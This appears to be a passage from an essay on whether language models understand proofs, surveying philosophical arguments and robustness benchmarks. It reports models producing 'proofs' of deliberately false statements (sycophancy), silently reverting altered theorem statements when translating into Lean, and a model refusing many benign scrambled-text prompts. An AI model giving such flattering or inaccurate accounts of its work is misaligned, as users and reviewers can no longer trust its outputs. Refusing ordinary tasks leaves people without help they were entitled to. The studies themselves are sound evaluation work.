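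Another mimic treats the proof as a template and replaces every 2 that came from √2 with n. The crucial line becomes "n divides a², so n divides a". This works for 3 and 23. It fails for 8, which divides 4² but not 4, so the proof is wrong even though √8 is irrational. For 4, the conclusion is also false, because √4 is 2. The line is valid exactly when no square larger than 1 divides n. If p² divides n for some prime p, then a = n/p is a counterexample. About 61% of whole numbers have no such square factor, so someone who fills in the template blindly will write a correct proof more often than not.

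A third mimic relies on a shortcut. The step from "2 divides a²" to "2 divides a" may seem to hold simply because 2 can't be broken into smaller factors. Among whole numbers this is a safe guide. But consider the numbers x + y√−5, where x and y are integers. Here too, 2 can't be broken into smaller factors, yet

$$(1+\sqrt{-5})^2 = -4+2\sqrt{-5} = 2(-2+\sqrt{-5}),$$

so 2 divides the square of 1 + √−5 without dividing 1 + √−5 itself. What the step really needs is that 2 never divides a product without dividing one of the factors. A writer who relies on the shortcut will produce correct proofs throughout school arithmetic and a false one here.

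The last kind of mimic generates plausible text and lets a checker discard the failures. Suppose it writes Lean proofs that √8 is irrational. Most attempts include the false line about 8, and the kernel rejects them. Eventually one attempt has 2 in place of 8 in that line, perhaps because 2 is so common in proofs of this kind. It then repeats the argument once more, and the kernel accepts the proof. The system delivers only correct proofs, and it isn't limited to theorems that resemble familiar ones.

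Its limit is the number of attempts it needs. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and an attempt must get all of them right. A writer that chooses a suitable next step nine times in ten will complete about one proof in 194, so 500 attempts will probably be enough. A writer that chooses well one time in ten would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts. If the checker could point out each unsuitable step immediately, even this writer would need only about ten tries per step, or 500 in all. But a kernel confirms only that a step is legal, and most legal steps don't help complete the proof. Dividing the proof into lemmas, as the Claude agents did with Fermat's Last Theorem, gives the checker smaller pieces to check, but something still has to choose the lemmas.

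### From prediction to parroting

One argument that language models can only mimic starts from their training. Emily Bender and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Tanswell and Berg quote this description and add that a model's outputs remain inherently statistical even with newer techniques, such as letting it write out intermediate reasoning.

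Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call one version of this argument the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all the model does, and so it can't reason. This overlooks the fact that developers go on to train models for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Predicting the next line of a proof might involve working out what follows from the previous lines or filling in a template, and calling it "prediction" doesn't tell us which happened.

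Tanswell and Berg also consider an argument from planning. Hamami and Morris hold that a written proof reports an activity that somebody planned and carried out. If so, a model that writes "we need to show" without having that aim is only imitating mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg are sympathetic to this argument but don't rely on it, because it may amount to defining mathematics as something only humans can do. The argument also assumes that models don't plan, a factual claim that may be false of current ones.

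### A machine that looks everything up

Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how his imaginary machine with an answer to everything would work. Programmers list every possible conversation, up to an hour of typing, in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines.

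Block's premises are that the machine is possible, that it can respond sensibly to anything an interrogator says, and that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If all three are true, the capacity to respond sensibly doesn't guarantee intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses. The same reasoning applies to understanding proofs, since an interrogator could spend the hour asking about Zagier's proof.

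Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour doesn't count as intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

To support the comparison with a toaster, Block tells a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so his brilliant play isn't evidence of his own intelligence. Similarly, whenever the machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first.

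This explanation doesn't work well for new theorems. The machine could echo a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if somebody had put one on the list, and nobody had one before November 2026. Block points out that it is logically possible for the list to come into existence without programmers. But then the machine isn't echoing anybody, and he has to rely on his other reason for calling it unintelligent, that its processing lacks a certain "richness". He admits he can't say much about what this richness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

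The more common reply, which Block himself discusses, is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that one logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim.

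### Counting the entries

Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, thinks that size matters more than Block allows. He imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a book. People hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back the sums. Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, a section within each chapter for every possible second number, and so on up to the twentieth number, where the sum is given. Someone who uses Book A isn't adding, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A partial copy with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considers about the limit of what anyone could store, would have essentially no chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

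Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realize they are adding. The other book, which would let you get the sums right without adding, can't exist.

Someone who uses a large table can still be adding. Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, with instructions for using it repeatedly to add up a long list. He counts this as addition too, only with 10¹⁰ "digits" instead of ten. But if the person in the room only ever had to add two ten-digit numbers, and did it by consulting the device once, Levesque wouldn't say that the person could add, because this procedure, unlike the first, doesn't extend to other lists.

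We can also count entries for questions about proofs. Suppose we take the template for √n and a 30-digit number n, and ask for a whole number a such that n divides a² but not a, or for "none" if there isn't one. There are 9 × 10²⁹ possible questions. A model with a trillion parameters that stored one answer in each parameter would cover about one question in 10¹⁸, so if it regularly answers new questions correctly, it isn't looking the answers up.

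It could still be using a few narrow rules. Imagine a system that checks only whether n is divisible by 4, 9 or 25, using the last two digits and the sum of all the digits. If it is, the system answers n/2, n/3 or n/5 respectively, and otherwise "none". The system has no table of answers and doesn't contain the general rule about square factors, yet it is right for about 97% of 30-digit numbers. It fails, for example, when n is 49 times a large prime, because the correct answer is n/7.

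According to Millière and Buckner, sophisticated sceptics accept that language models don't just repeat stored text, but think that they mostly succeed by interpolating between memorized examples and fail on problems too different from those examples. There is also some evidence that models add numbers by combining many narrow rules.

Levesque's argument doesn't rule this out, because the person in his room gets every sum right. He would call any procedure that did this "addition", as long as it used no other source of information and extended easily to other lists. He compares it to a method of multiplication published in 1962, which is much faster than the school method and quite unlike it, but still clearly multiplication. By this standard, narrow rules would amount to a general method, though an unusual one, only if together they covered every case. Rules with gaps could still pass a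 test that happened to miss those gaps. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, accepts that "cheap tricks" can produce a good semblance of a behaviour, but denies that intelligence is only a bag of tricks.

Block and Levesque could both be right. Block shows that the right behaviour isn't the same as understanding, and Levesque shows that among systems that could actually exist, enough of the right behaviour is good evidence of a general method. A defender of the behavioural definition could add that the system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the new definition refers to what happens inside the system. But language models aren't examples of his machine. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some text word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they produce text that isn't in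 their training data.

### Symbols without meaning

John Searle intends his argument to apply to any program, however general its method, so counting entries doesn't answer it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. These are rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He says that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

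The best-known reply is that Searle is one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on what he memorized. A person who memorizes Book B learns to add. We don't know what a book for Chinese would have to contain, so Levesque thinks we have no reason to trust Searle's intuition about someone who had memorized it.

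Searle's best answer draws on his earlier example of a program that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. The part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that follows the rules knows only that one squiggle comes after another. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. As Millière and Buckner summarize it, a model can't learn meaning because it learns only from text, and meaning requires a connection between text and the world. The model is like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language.

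One reply is that a speaker can inherit a word's reference from the people who used it before. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to a person because of a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about that person. A model that learned the name from human writing might be part of the same chain. This reply is promising for a name like "Napoleon", but less so for "13", because nobody ever encountered the number and named it the way people named Napoleon.

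A reply better suited to mathematics starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that at least some concepts get their meaning from the part they play in reasoning. Block (1986) defended a theory of this kind in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. When Searle reads stories about restaurants in Chinese, he lacks a connection between the symbols and things like hamburgers. If the stories were about pure mathematics, it would be harder to say what he lacked. For example, nothing in arithmetic distinguishes the number i from −i. Someone who knows all the rules for calculating with i isn't missing a fact about which square root of −1 it "really" is, because there is no such fact.

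Of the problems Millière and Buckner raise for this approach, the most serious here is that statistical patterns learned from text may only simulate the role a concept plays in reasoning, without any standard that makes some uses correct and others mistaken. But developers also train models on formal proofs that a kernel checks. If a model uses "divides" in a way that doesn't fit the definition, its proofs fail, and training makes such uses less likely. This supplies a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how often people write something, though it doesn't prove that the model means what we mean by "divides".

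The rules may also fail to settle what the symbols refer to. In the 1930s the logician Thoralf Skolem showed that axioms for the whole numbers, if written in first-order logic, are also true of other structures, which contain extra "numbers" that come after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers. A model that had mastered the axioms might, in principle, be referring to one of those structures. But human mathematicians are in much the same position. Contact with the physical world doesn't help them, because nobody can point to all the whole numbers.

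The argument that form doesn't give meaning is therefore weaker for pure mathematics than for restaurants. It is stronger when a proof depends on something besides symbols, such as the windmill picture for Zagier's map, or when someone applies a theorem to cicadas. But even if use fixes meaning in mathematics, understanding a proof requires more than using its terms correctly. Lean's kernel applies the rules of inference flawlessly to "divides" and "prime", but like Searle in his room, it follows rules without understanding, and so doesn't grasp why McKay counted the same set twice.

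### Rules that agree so far

Tanswell and Berg base their main argument on a puzzle that Kripke found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke defined an operation called "quus" that gives the same answers as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number, larger than any that people have used so far, and different answers after that. Everything a person has ever added fits quus as well as it fits plus. Tanswell and Berg suggest that a model might have picked up an even stranger concept, on which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it is 5. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

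1. A model learns its concepts from finitely many examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
3. So a model may depart from our concepts in the next case, however often it has agreed with us before.
4. Mathematical justification requires more than a good record.

They conclude that a model's producing a proof can't by itself give us mathematical justification for the theorem, however reliable the model becomes.

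The Miller–Rabin test makes the fourth premise easier to accept. It checks whether a large number is prime by trying it against randomly chosen smaller numbers. A composite number passes a single trial at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 50 independent trials is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Fifty passes are probably more reliable than most published proofs, but mathematicians don't count them as a proof that the number is prime. Tanswell and Berg adopt the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's idea that an expert should be able to become convinced by a proof just by considering its steps. With the Miller–Rabin test, she also has to trust that someone chose the numbers at random.

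The puzzle about quus seems to apply just as much to people, because they too learned to add from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that they are not offering a general sceptical argument. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely pick up deviant concepts and are easy to correct when they do. Language models don't share our biology or way of life, and they have already behaved in strange and arbitrary ways, so Tanswell and Berg think we have a specific reason to worry about them.

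This distinction is reasonable, but it undermines Tanswell and Berg's claim that no amount of reliability would be enough. If the worry is about models' strange behaviour, it should diminish as the behaviour improves, and much of the evidence they cite is about GPT-4 and earlier models. If the worry is instead that past agreement never guarantees future agreement, better behaviour won't remove it, but it applies to humans too.

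Shared biology doesn't guarantee that people will extend a concept in the same way, although Tanswell and Berg could say that our confidence in other people rests on it as well as on their record. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed that certain new kinds of number factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville questioned the assumption at once, and Ernst Kummer had already shown that it was false in general. Lamé made much the same mistake as the mimic who relies on a shortcut about 2, and other mathematicians caught it by checking that step.

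Checking also seems to be a good answer to the argument about models. If a model writes that 2 + 2 is 5 on line 1389, a careful reader will see the mistake, whatever concept of addition produced it. Tanswell and Berg accept that a proof can give mathematical justification if people can check it in the traditional way, but they doubt that people can check complex proofs by models this way. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a human watches for errors. People are bad at constant vigilance, and they get worse as errors become rarer. Mathematicians also know where human proofs tend to go wrong, but a model's mistakes can turn up anywhere, in confident-sounding prose.

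They don't think a proof checker solves this problem if a language model first has to translate an informal proof into Lean. There are many ways to translate a valid proof badly, so the original may still be valid even if the checker rejects the translation. The model may also have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption to a translation that the checker accepts. This is a real concern, since Buzzard found that some of OpenAI's Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

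The concern has much less force when people have vetted the formal statement and the proof is in Lean, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the kernel accepts the proof doesn't depend on what the model meant by its terms. Tanswell and Berg might still compare such a result with the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, where our trust depends on errors being unlikely. But that concerns how we know the theorem, and a model could understand its proof even if we had no mathematical justification for trusting it. A model whose concept of addition differed from ours only for numbers that nobody will ever use could still explain every step of McKay's proof and answer every what-if question about it, and it would be odd to call that mimicry.

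### Conscious grasp and the right history

Searle later put his conclusion partly in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as writing in 2010 that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, or for having thoughts that are about something. One could argue that understanding a proof requires consciously grasping how it fits together, and that models aren't conscious, so they don't understand any proofs.

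The first premise has some appeal. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and whose understanding seems to deepen on seeing the two represented side by side by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. The windmills do something similar for Zagier's three formulas. But the experience may matter only because of what the person retains from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody can form an adequate idea of love without experiencing it, but that the understanding consists in the idea and not in the experience.

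Someone who understands McKay's proof still understands it when she is asleep, so understanding a proof also doesn't plausibly require being conscious of it all the time. A defender of the premise could say that she must at least be able to bring the proof to mind consciously. That would still exclude a system that could never be conscious, even if it could explain the reason for every step and repair the proof when somebody changed a hypothesis. Whether people find this acceptable or absurd probably depends on whether they use "understand" for something that includes an experience.

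The second premise, that models aren't conscious, is no easier to establish. There is no accepted measure of experience in machines, and a model's own reports are poor evidence because its training data is full of people describing their experiences.

The argument from history is that a system can understand something only if it acquired its abilities in the right way. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A different Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same state. The system seems to understand the first Alex but not the second, even though its internal state fits both equally well. Millière and Buckner describe a more general reason to care about history. An internal state can misrepresent something only if there is something it is supposed to represent, and many philosophers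 think that a history of selection or learning determines what that is.

Suppose a freak accident in a computer's memory produced an exact copy of a trained model. On a strict version of this view, the copy wouldn't understand any proofs, even though it would answer every question as the original would. Most people would probably find this harder to accept about number theory than about Alex, because understanding Alex involves a relation to a particular person. If the copy could explain why Zagier's proof fails for 21, it is hard to see what having been trained would add to its understanding.

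Strict historical views also give no clear reason to exclude ordinary trained models. These models' abilities have a history of selection, since training keeps whatever helps to produce proofs that pass checks. A critic would have to explain why this is the wrong kind of history, perhaps because the model has never taken part in a mathematical community. But that objection would also count against an isolated person who had learned mathematics only from books.

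History does matter when the question is how a system obtained one particular proof. Tanswell and Berg say they would be less impressed by a student who won an Olympiad gold medal after somebody had given her the answers. She might still understand the answers, but her written solutions would no longer be evidence that she does.

### What evidence could settle

Researchers can investigate several of these disputes. They can search the training data for a proof that a model may have memorized, and test the model with questions on which a narrow rule and a general method would give different answers. They can look inside a model for states that correspond to aims and sub-aims, and count how often its use of a concept departs from ours as problems become less familiar. Results like these could show whether a particular model was mimicking a particular proof. They would also help answer the more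 modest version of Tanswell and Berg's argument, which depends on how models behave.

Evidence can't settle Block's claim that behaviour and understanding differ, because his argument only needs his machine to be possible. Evidence also can't remove the general puzzle about quus, because any set of tests is finite. A philosopher can ask which rule the model's answers follow in cases that will never arise, and can ask the same about a mechanism inside the model. Scientists might be able to test whether a model is conscious if they had an accepted theory of experience, but they would still have to decide whether understanding a proof requires experience.

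Searle's argument is the hardest to refute with evidence. He grants that the answers are perfect and allows the program to be as sophisticated as anyone likes. If researchers found a circuit in a model that tracked exactly why every step of McKay's proof was there, he could say that they had found more symbol manipulation.

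## Tests of behaviour: changing the wording and changing the mathematics

A behavioural criterion is based only on what a system outputs across many inputs, so its value depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Researchers who want to tell competence from shortcuts usually take a problem, alter it and compare the two answers. The answers should show both stability, which means staying the same when only the wording changes, and sensitivity, which means changing to match when the mathematics changes.

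A system can meet either demand and fail the other. A program that replies "true" to every statement gives the same answer when the wording changes, but also when the mathematics does. A program that looks up its answers by the exact spelling of the question could be right about a thousand different theorems and still fail if a question used m instead of n. The mimic who fills in a template for √2 can cope with new letters, but writes the same line for 8 as for 3, although the line is true only for 3.

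### Turning what-if questions into a test

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, argue that we should judge a machine's understanding the way examiners judge a student's, by marking answers to questions rather than looking inside. Like Avigad, they treat understanding as a matter of abilities, and they see no reason why a system that works differently from a brain couldn't have those abilities. Their paper is about natural science, but their test design carries over to proofs with little change.

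They propose three kinds of question to measure how well an agent understands a phenomenon. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for an explanation, and often for a contrast, such as why one patient recovered after a treatment and another did not. What-if questions ask how things would differ in other circumstances. The change may be to a quantity within the system, such as the stiffness of a spring, or come from outside, as when the spring breaks. For Zagier's proof, a what-question might ask where the map sends (1, 3, 1), a why-question why the number of fixed points has to be odd, and a what-if question what happens to the argument when 21 replaces the prime.

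Barman and colleagues consider the objection that what-if questions would be enough. They reply that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but not the other way round. A test of only what-if questions would therefore give no credit for partial understanding and wouldn't show how close someone was to a better understanding. Mathematics gives a stronger reason to keep the why-questions, because the brute-force calculator can determine whether any n is a sum of two squares but can't explain why. Correct answers to what-if questions therefore don't guarantee an ability to answer why-questions.

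Barman and colleagues did not run their test on any model. They advise anyone who builds such a test to have experts write the questions, to repeat the test several times and to keep the answers off the internet. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents a similar, later benchmark of 220 open-ended what-if questions about science, technology, history and society. Such questions often have no single correct conclusion, so each comes with its own list of marking criteria. Marking can be much stricter in mathematics, where the question of how many fixed points Zagier's map has for 21 has only one correct answer, which is two.

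### The same mathematics in other words

GSM-Symbolic strongly influenced the practice of testing models on many versions of one problem. In that study, Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Proofs can be changed more radically, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what anything is called.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, applied this idea to the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises in which players build up arithmetic from its basic axioms. Li replaced the names of the definitions, operations and theorems with random strings. To see the effect, suppose we have an object k, an operation w that turns each object into another, and a way ⋆ of combining two objects, with these rules:

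$$x \star k = x, \qquad x \star w(y) = w(x \star y).$$

The task is to prove that k ⋆ x = x for every x that we can reach from k by applying w repeatedly. For k itself, the first rule gives k ⋆ k = k. If k ⋆ x = x, then k ⋆ w(x) = w(k ⋆ x) = w(x), so the claim also holds for w(x). If we write k as 0, w as adding one and ⋆ as addition, the same steps prove that 0 + x = x.

Li tested five models on 68 exercises at six degrees of scrambling, from none to complete. Each model tried each exercise five times at each degree, for a total of 10,200 attempts. Every prompt contained the definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted commands, so the models didn't need to remember a library. Lean checked the proofs.

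Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate. The probability of seeing differences at least as large by chance was 0.024 for GPT-4o and 0.0001 for Sonnet. It was higher for three models that reason at length before answering: 0.086 for GPT-5, 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.31 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Li's conclusion that these three kept the same accuracy goes a little too far, because a drop could have gone undetected, and GPT-5's result is borderline. Still, if the models had relied mostly on names, complete scrambling should have caused a large and obvious drop.

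All five models took longer when the names were scrambled. Li attributes this to the extra work of reasoning without familiar cues, but part of the cause may be tokenization. Random strings usually break into more tokens than ordinary words, so a model has more to process and generate even if its reasoning is the same.

Li also points out that scrambling leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could recognize addition behind the strange names. None of the models did so openly, and it isn't clear that doing so would have been cheating. Mathematicians admire people who see that an unfamiliar structure is really a familiar one, for example by noticing Fermat's little theorem inside McKay's proof.

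Renaming is a mild change, since a simple program could undo it. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, had experts rewrite problems so that they looked quite different but required the same ideas. Their collection contains 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, and 30 of them have a second version of this kind. In one original, the task is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) fill the triangle where x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. In the reworded version, the task is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.)

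Yuan and colleagues counted the problems that each system could prove in Lean in one version but not in the other:

| System | Proved only the original | Proved only the reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| All 14 systems added together | 46 | 20 |

Hardly any system did better on the new wording, but the numbers are tiny. If both versions were equally hard, a split as lopsided as 6 to 0 would occur about one time in 32, which isn't very surprising among 14 systems. We can learn nothing from a split of 2 to 1. Combining the systems' results doesn't help much, because they were all tested on the same 30 problems.

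The rewording may also have made some problems harder. Proving the second statement about the triangle requires knowing or showing that every convex set containing the three points also contains their weighted averages. This extra step is small for a person, but in Lean it could easily determine whether the proof gets finished.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested a different task. They asked seven models to translate 744 problems with informal proofs into Lean, giving each problem in its original wording and in four paraphrases. On one of the two sets of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a fully correct translation between 17.2% and 22.5% of the time, depending on the paraphrase. Rewording can also reverse the ranking of models. ProofBridge, a model built for this kind of translation, beat Gemini by 4.1 percentage points on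 the original wording but lost to it on all four paraphrases.

Paraphrasing sometimes helped. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 1.2% on the original wording and 12.7% on one paraphrase. The mathematics was the same in both, so a lack of mathematical ability can't fully explain the low score on the original.

### Different mathematics in nearly the same words

One way to test sensitivity is to make a true statement false and ask for a proof. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used the language model GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then revised or discarded these statements.

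One of the original problems is to find all functions f from the integers of at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. The function that is always 0 obviously works, and it is the only one. The altered problem is to prove that there is another.

A false statement has no valid proof, so any proof a model offers for one must contain a mistake. Petrov and colleagues asked ten models to prove 504 false statements. GPT-5 did best, but still offered a "proof" for 29.0% of them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%. They call this sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's incorrect claim.

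A more informative comparison is between the proof problems a model could solve in their original form and those it couldn't. GPT-5 accepted the false version of 47.7% of the problems it couldn't solve, but only 21.5% of those it could. This is what we would expect if understanding a problem helps a model notice when the statement is wrong. But 21.5% is still high for theorems the model could prove in their correct form.

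Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it lowered its rate from 70.2% to about 36%. The model could apparently tell that many of the statements were false, but hadn't done so until reminded to check. Most of the drop came from answers that proved the correct theorem without mentioning that the question had stated a different one.

Gui and colleagues measured this kind of silent repair directly. They changed a single number or symbol in an informal proof, or deleted the justification for one step, and asked the same seven models to translate the result into Lean. They made 2,637 such changes, some of them in the theorem statement. In one proof, they changed a step that rewrote 4 as 2² so that it rewrote 4 as 5². ProofBridge's translation used 2². Gui and colleagues call a translation faithful if it keeps the change, whether or not Lean accepts it, and reverted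 if it restores the original.

When a number or symbol inside the proof was changed, the five models not built for translating proofs kept the change in only 6.3% of the cases that Gui and colleagues could classify. Of the two specialized systems, ProofBridge kept it in 41.8% and ProofFlow in 26.1%. All seven kept changes to the statement more often. On one set of problems, ProofBridge kept about 80% of those changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 23%.

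Undoing a change inside a proof isn't obviously a failure of understanding. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and 4 = 5² has no proof. A competent person with the same instructions would probably also write 2², though she would likely mention the correction. The best response to an altered proof is to point out the wrong step, and neither "faithful" nor "reverted" describes that.

A change to the statement is harder to excuse. A model that restores the original statement has translated a different theorem from the one in the question. Buzzard found a similar mismatch in the Lean code attached to some of OpenAI's papers. The request for code that compiles may still have encouraged the change, because altering a number usually makes a theorem false, and then no proof of it would compile.

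### Vector spaces and modules

Changing the wording sometimes changes the mathematics, because a word can imply a hypothesis that nobody writes down. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to restate results from one branch of mathematics in the language of a more general one, and checked whether the restatements kept these hypotheses.

Their main example is the move from vector spaces to modules. A vector space consists of things that one can add together and multiply by numbers from a field, a number system like the rational numbers, where one can divide by anything except 0. A module is the same except that the numbers may come from a ring, such as the integers, where division may be impossible. Every vector space is therefore a module, but the phrase "vector space" adds the hypothesis that the numbers form a field.

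Every vector space has a basis, a set of elements from which one can build each element in exactly one way. Claude Opus 5 translated this into module theory as "Every module admits a basis", which is false. The module {0, 1} over the integers, with 1 + 1 = 0, has no basis. A basis would have to contain 1, but then one could build 0 as both 0 · 1 and 2 · 1. A correct translation has to add that the ring is a field.

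Leaving out the hypothesis doesn't always make the result false. Suppose P is a linear map from a vector space to itself, and applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once. Then each element v splits in exactly one way into a part that P sends to 0 and a part in the image of P, namely v = (v − Pv) + Pv. The proof doesn't use division, so the theorem also holds for modules. Opus 5 replaced the vector space with a module here, and the result was correct.

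It made the same replacement in the theorem that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, a second subspace that shares only 0 with the first and together with it spans the whole space. This time the resulting statement was false. The even numbers form a module inside the integers, and a complement would have to contain some nonzero number m, so both would contain the nonzero number 2m.

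Someone who understands the two proofs knows that only one of them needs division. Avigad's list includes this ability to say where a proof uses each hypothesis. Wang and colleagues argue that the models lack this ability, or at least don't use it here, and just replace one set of nouns with another.

Seven models each translated 45 statements into the more general language, which widened the claim in 60.6% of the 315 rewrites and never narrowed it. Opus 5 widened the claim least often (46.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 most often (73.3%), although the differences among the seven models could be due to chance. Translating in the opposite direction narrowed the claim in 28.3% of rewrites and widened it in 0.3%.

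In their abstract, Wang and colleagues also report that 21.6% of model rewrites and 4.2% of "human statements" contain the hypothesis that would have prevented the widening. Both figures measure rewrites by models. The 21.6% is for Opus 5 alone, which stated the hypothesis in 8 of 37 rewrites. The 4.2% is for three models that rewrote statements people had written for ProofWiki, an online encyclopaedia of proofs, and stated the hypothesis in 3 of 72 rewrites. Nobody asked mathematicians to do the task, so the figures don't show that models are more careful than people.

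Wang and colleagues searched 27,461 human-written ProofWiki statements for the same hypotheses and found them in between 17% and 47% of the statements in the less general language, depending on the subject. But the hypotheses are redundant in that language, so these figures don't measure how often a person would remember to add them when they become necessary.

The 60.6% figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A mathematician might generalize a claim on purpose, because a more general theorem is usually better if it is true. The basic prompt was to rewrite each statement in the language of another field, with no instruction to keep it equally strong. In an earlier run with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judges marked at least 94% of the more general rewrites as true, so the false theorem about bases isn't typical.

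Some evidence suggests that Opus 5 took truth into account. When leaving out the hypothesis would have made the statement false, it avoided widening the statement without saying so in 6 of 12 cases, compared with 2 of 33 otherwise. This fits poorly with the idea that it only swaps nouns. But the difference could also arise because many of the statements that need their hypothesis seem to come from probability theory, where Opus 5 may just be more used to stating it.

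When instructed to state every hypothesis needed to keep the claim exactly as strong, Opus 5 did so in 33 of 37 cases. For the theorem about bases, it specified a field, assumed the axiom of choice and added that the result isn't limited to finitely generated modules. It already had the relevant knowledge. But with this instruction it also stated the hypothesis more often when translating into the less general language, in 25 of 37 cases, up from 19 without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instruction made it write more without making it better at judging when the hypothesis matters. That seems a little harsh, since the prompt told it to state its hypotheses.

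### What a failure shows

An altered problem can be harder for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or mixing two problems together letter by letter, and told the models how to undo each change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did well. The five models with publicly available weights did worse, with average drops in accuracy of up to 54% and a complete collapse on some kinds of scrambling. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts.

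A refusal doesn't show whether a model can solve the problem. The drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret, because a model can fail for reasons other than not knowing the mathematics. People can undo these scramblings with pen and paper, but a language model works on tokens rather than letters, so reversed spelling is a much bigger obstacle for it. The models also had a limited number of tokens, and running out counted as a failure.

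Lean can be an obstacle of the same kind. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and a specialized model called Goedel-Prover-SFT each proved 10.62% of the theorems in Lean. When asked which result or idea would be most useful for proving each theorem, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 83% of the time and Goedel-Prover-SFT 21%, about the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models with the same proof score can therefore differ greatly in their ability to pick out the key idea. GPT-5.4's difficulty seems to be largely with writing Lean. An agent that ran the same model with access to Lean and its library proved 21 theorems that the model had missed on its own. Goedel-Prover-SFT's low score on the multiple-choice questions may understate its ability to identify key ideas, because its developers trained it to write Lean and not to answer questions in English.

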